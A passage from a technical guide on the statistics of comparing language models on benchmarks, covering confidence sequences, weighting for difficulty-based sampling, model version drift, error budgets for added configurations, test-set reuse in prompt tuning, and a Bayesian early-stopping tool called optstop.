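The most common mistake is to use a fixed-sample interval and recheck it as scores arrive. At 50% accuracy, Hoeffding's interval with α = 0.01 misses the true mean at least once in about 4% of runs of 10,000 questions. The evaluator can repair a finished run by computing confidence sequences from the saved scores, because these are valid at every stopping time, including one that a faulty rule chose. If the new intervals separate, the original winner is confirmed; otherwise the run can continue from where it stopped.

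Choosing questions by difficulty changes what the scores measure. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A gets 90% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones right, and B gets 76% and 60%, so their averages are 0.72 and 0.68 as before. If three quarters of the questions in the run are hard, the expected scores become 0.63 for A and 0.64 for B. With enough tests, the intervals will separate and the evaluator will wrongly name B with high confidence. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each score by the question type's share of the population divided by its share of the draws, which is 2 for easy questions and 2/3 for hard ones. The weighted scores range from 0 to 2, so a Hoeffding-type bound must use v = n instead of n/4. If nobody recorded the probabilities of the draws, the evaluator needs a new random sample.

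A model can change during the run, for instance when its provider updates it. If A's accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.66 after 5,000 tests, its sample mean after 10,000 will be about 0.69, still above B's 0.68. The interval covers A's average accuracy over the run, not the accuracy of the version users now get. The evaluator should fix the model version where the provider allows it, record the version with every score, and treat an updated model as a new configuration with its own confidence sequence. A change in an automatic judge is easier to repair if the evaluator has saved the answers, because one fixed version of the judge can regrade them all. This makes the scores consistent but does not correct errors that the judge makes throughout.

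Evaluators often add a configuration after seeing early results. If five configurations have used α = 0.01 each, adding a sixth at the same level raises the error limit to 6%. An evaluator who expects additions can instead give the j-th configuration added an error level of δ/(j(j + 1)). These levels never add up to more than δ, no matter how many configurations are added or why. With δ = 0.05, the sixth gets about 0.0012, which makes its stitched interval at 1,000 questions 11% wider than it would be with α = 0.01. The confidence sequence for an added configuration must use only scores on questions drawn after that configuration entered.

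Reusing test questions for tuning is harder to detect afterwards. Suppose a developer tries 50 variants of B's prompt on the same 200 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 0.68. If their errors are independent, the best variant will score about 0.75 on average and seem to beat A. Similar prompts lead to many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller. But no confidence sequence corrects for scores already used to choose the configuration. The developer should discard those scores and draw new questions for the comparison. If there are no new questions, the evaluator can include all 50 variants as configurations, divide δ among them as well, and limit the claim to the average on that benchmark.

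### Stopping on precision instead

Some evaluators care more about measuring each model's score accurately than about identifying the best model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when a Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given a statistical model and a prior. The default probability is 97%, and in the main experiment the interval had to be narrower than 0.05.

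The program stops repeating a question when that question's success rate is precise enough, and stops testing a model on a task when the average success rate over questions is precise enough. It can also stop before the interval reaches the target width if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. For success rates below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, to avoid stopping just before a rare success.

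Pilditch tested optstop on right-or-wrong scores, graded categories and continuous scores, each at low, medium and high levels of performance. A full run consisted of about 200 questions, each asked ten times. Stopping early would have reduced the number of answers by 57% to 97% across the nine settings, and by 81% on average. The resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Each full run includes the answers from its shortened version and shares their errors, so these differences do not measure the distance from the true mean.

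The guarantee covers the interval's width, not how often the interval contains the true mean. In a separate simulation with fixed sample sizes, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true population mean only about 80% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from the simulation's design. The program estimates the average over the questions it asked, but the simulation checked the intervals against the average over the whole population. Differences between questions added as much variance as the randomness in ten answers to each, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2. That alone would reduce coverage to about 82%. Pilditch defends stopping at will on the same Bayesian principle as Anscombe. Like confidence sequences, the method assumes that questions arrive in random order and that the model does not change. The evaluation software can shuffle the questions, but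 does not do so by default.

A narrow interval for each model does not limit the probability of naming the wrong model as best. With one answer per question, A would reach a width of 0.05 after about 1,500 questions, whether it is better than B by 0.04 or by 0.01. If B also stopped there, it would have the higher sample mean in about 1% of comparisons at the 0.04 gap and about 27% at the 0.01 gap.

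An evaluator who wants both kinds of result can use optstop to determine when to stop, and then compute confidence sequences from only the first answer to each question. First answers to randomly drawn questions are independent draws from the population, while repeated answers to one question are not. If the intervals separate, the evaluator can name a winner with error level δ. The precise scores are available either way.
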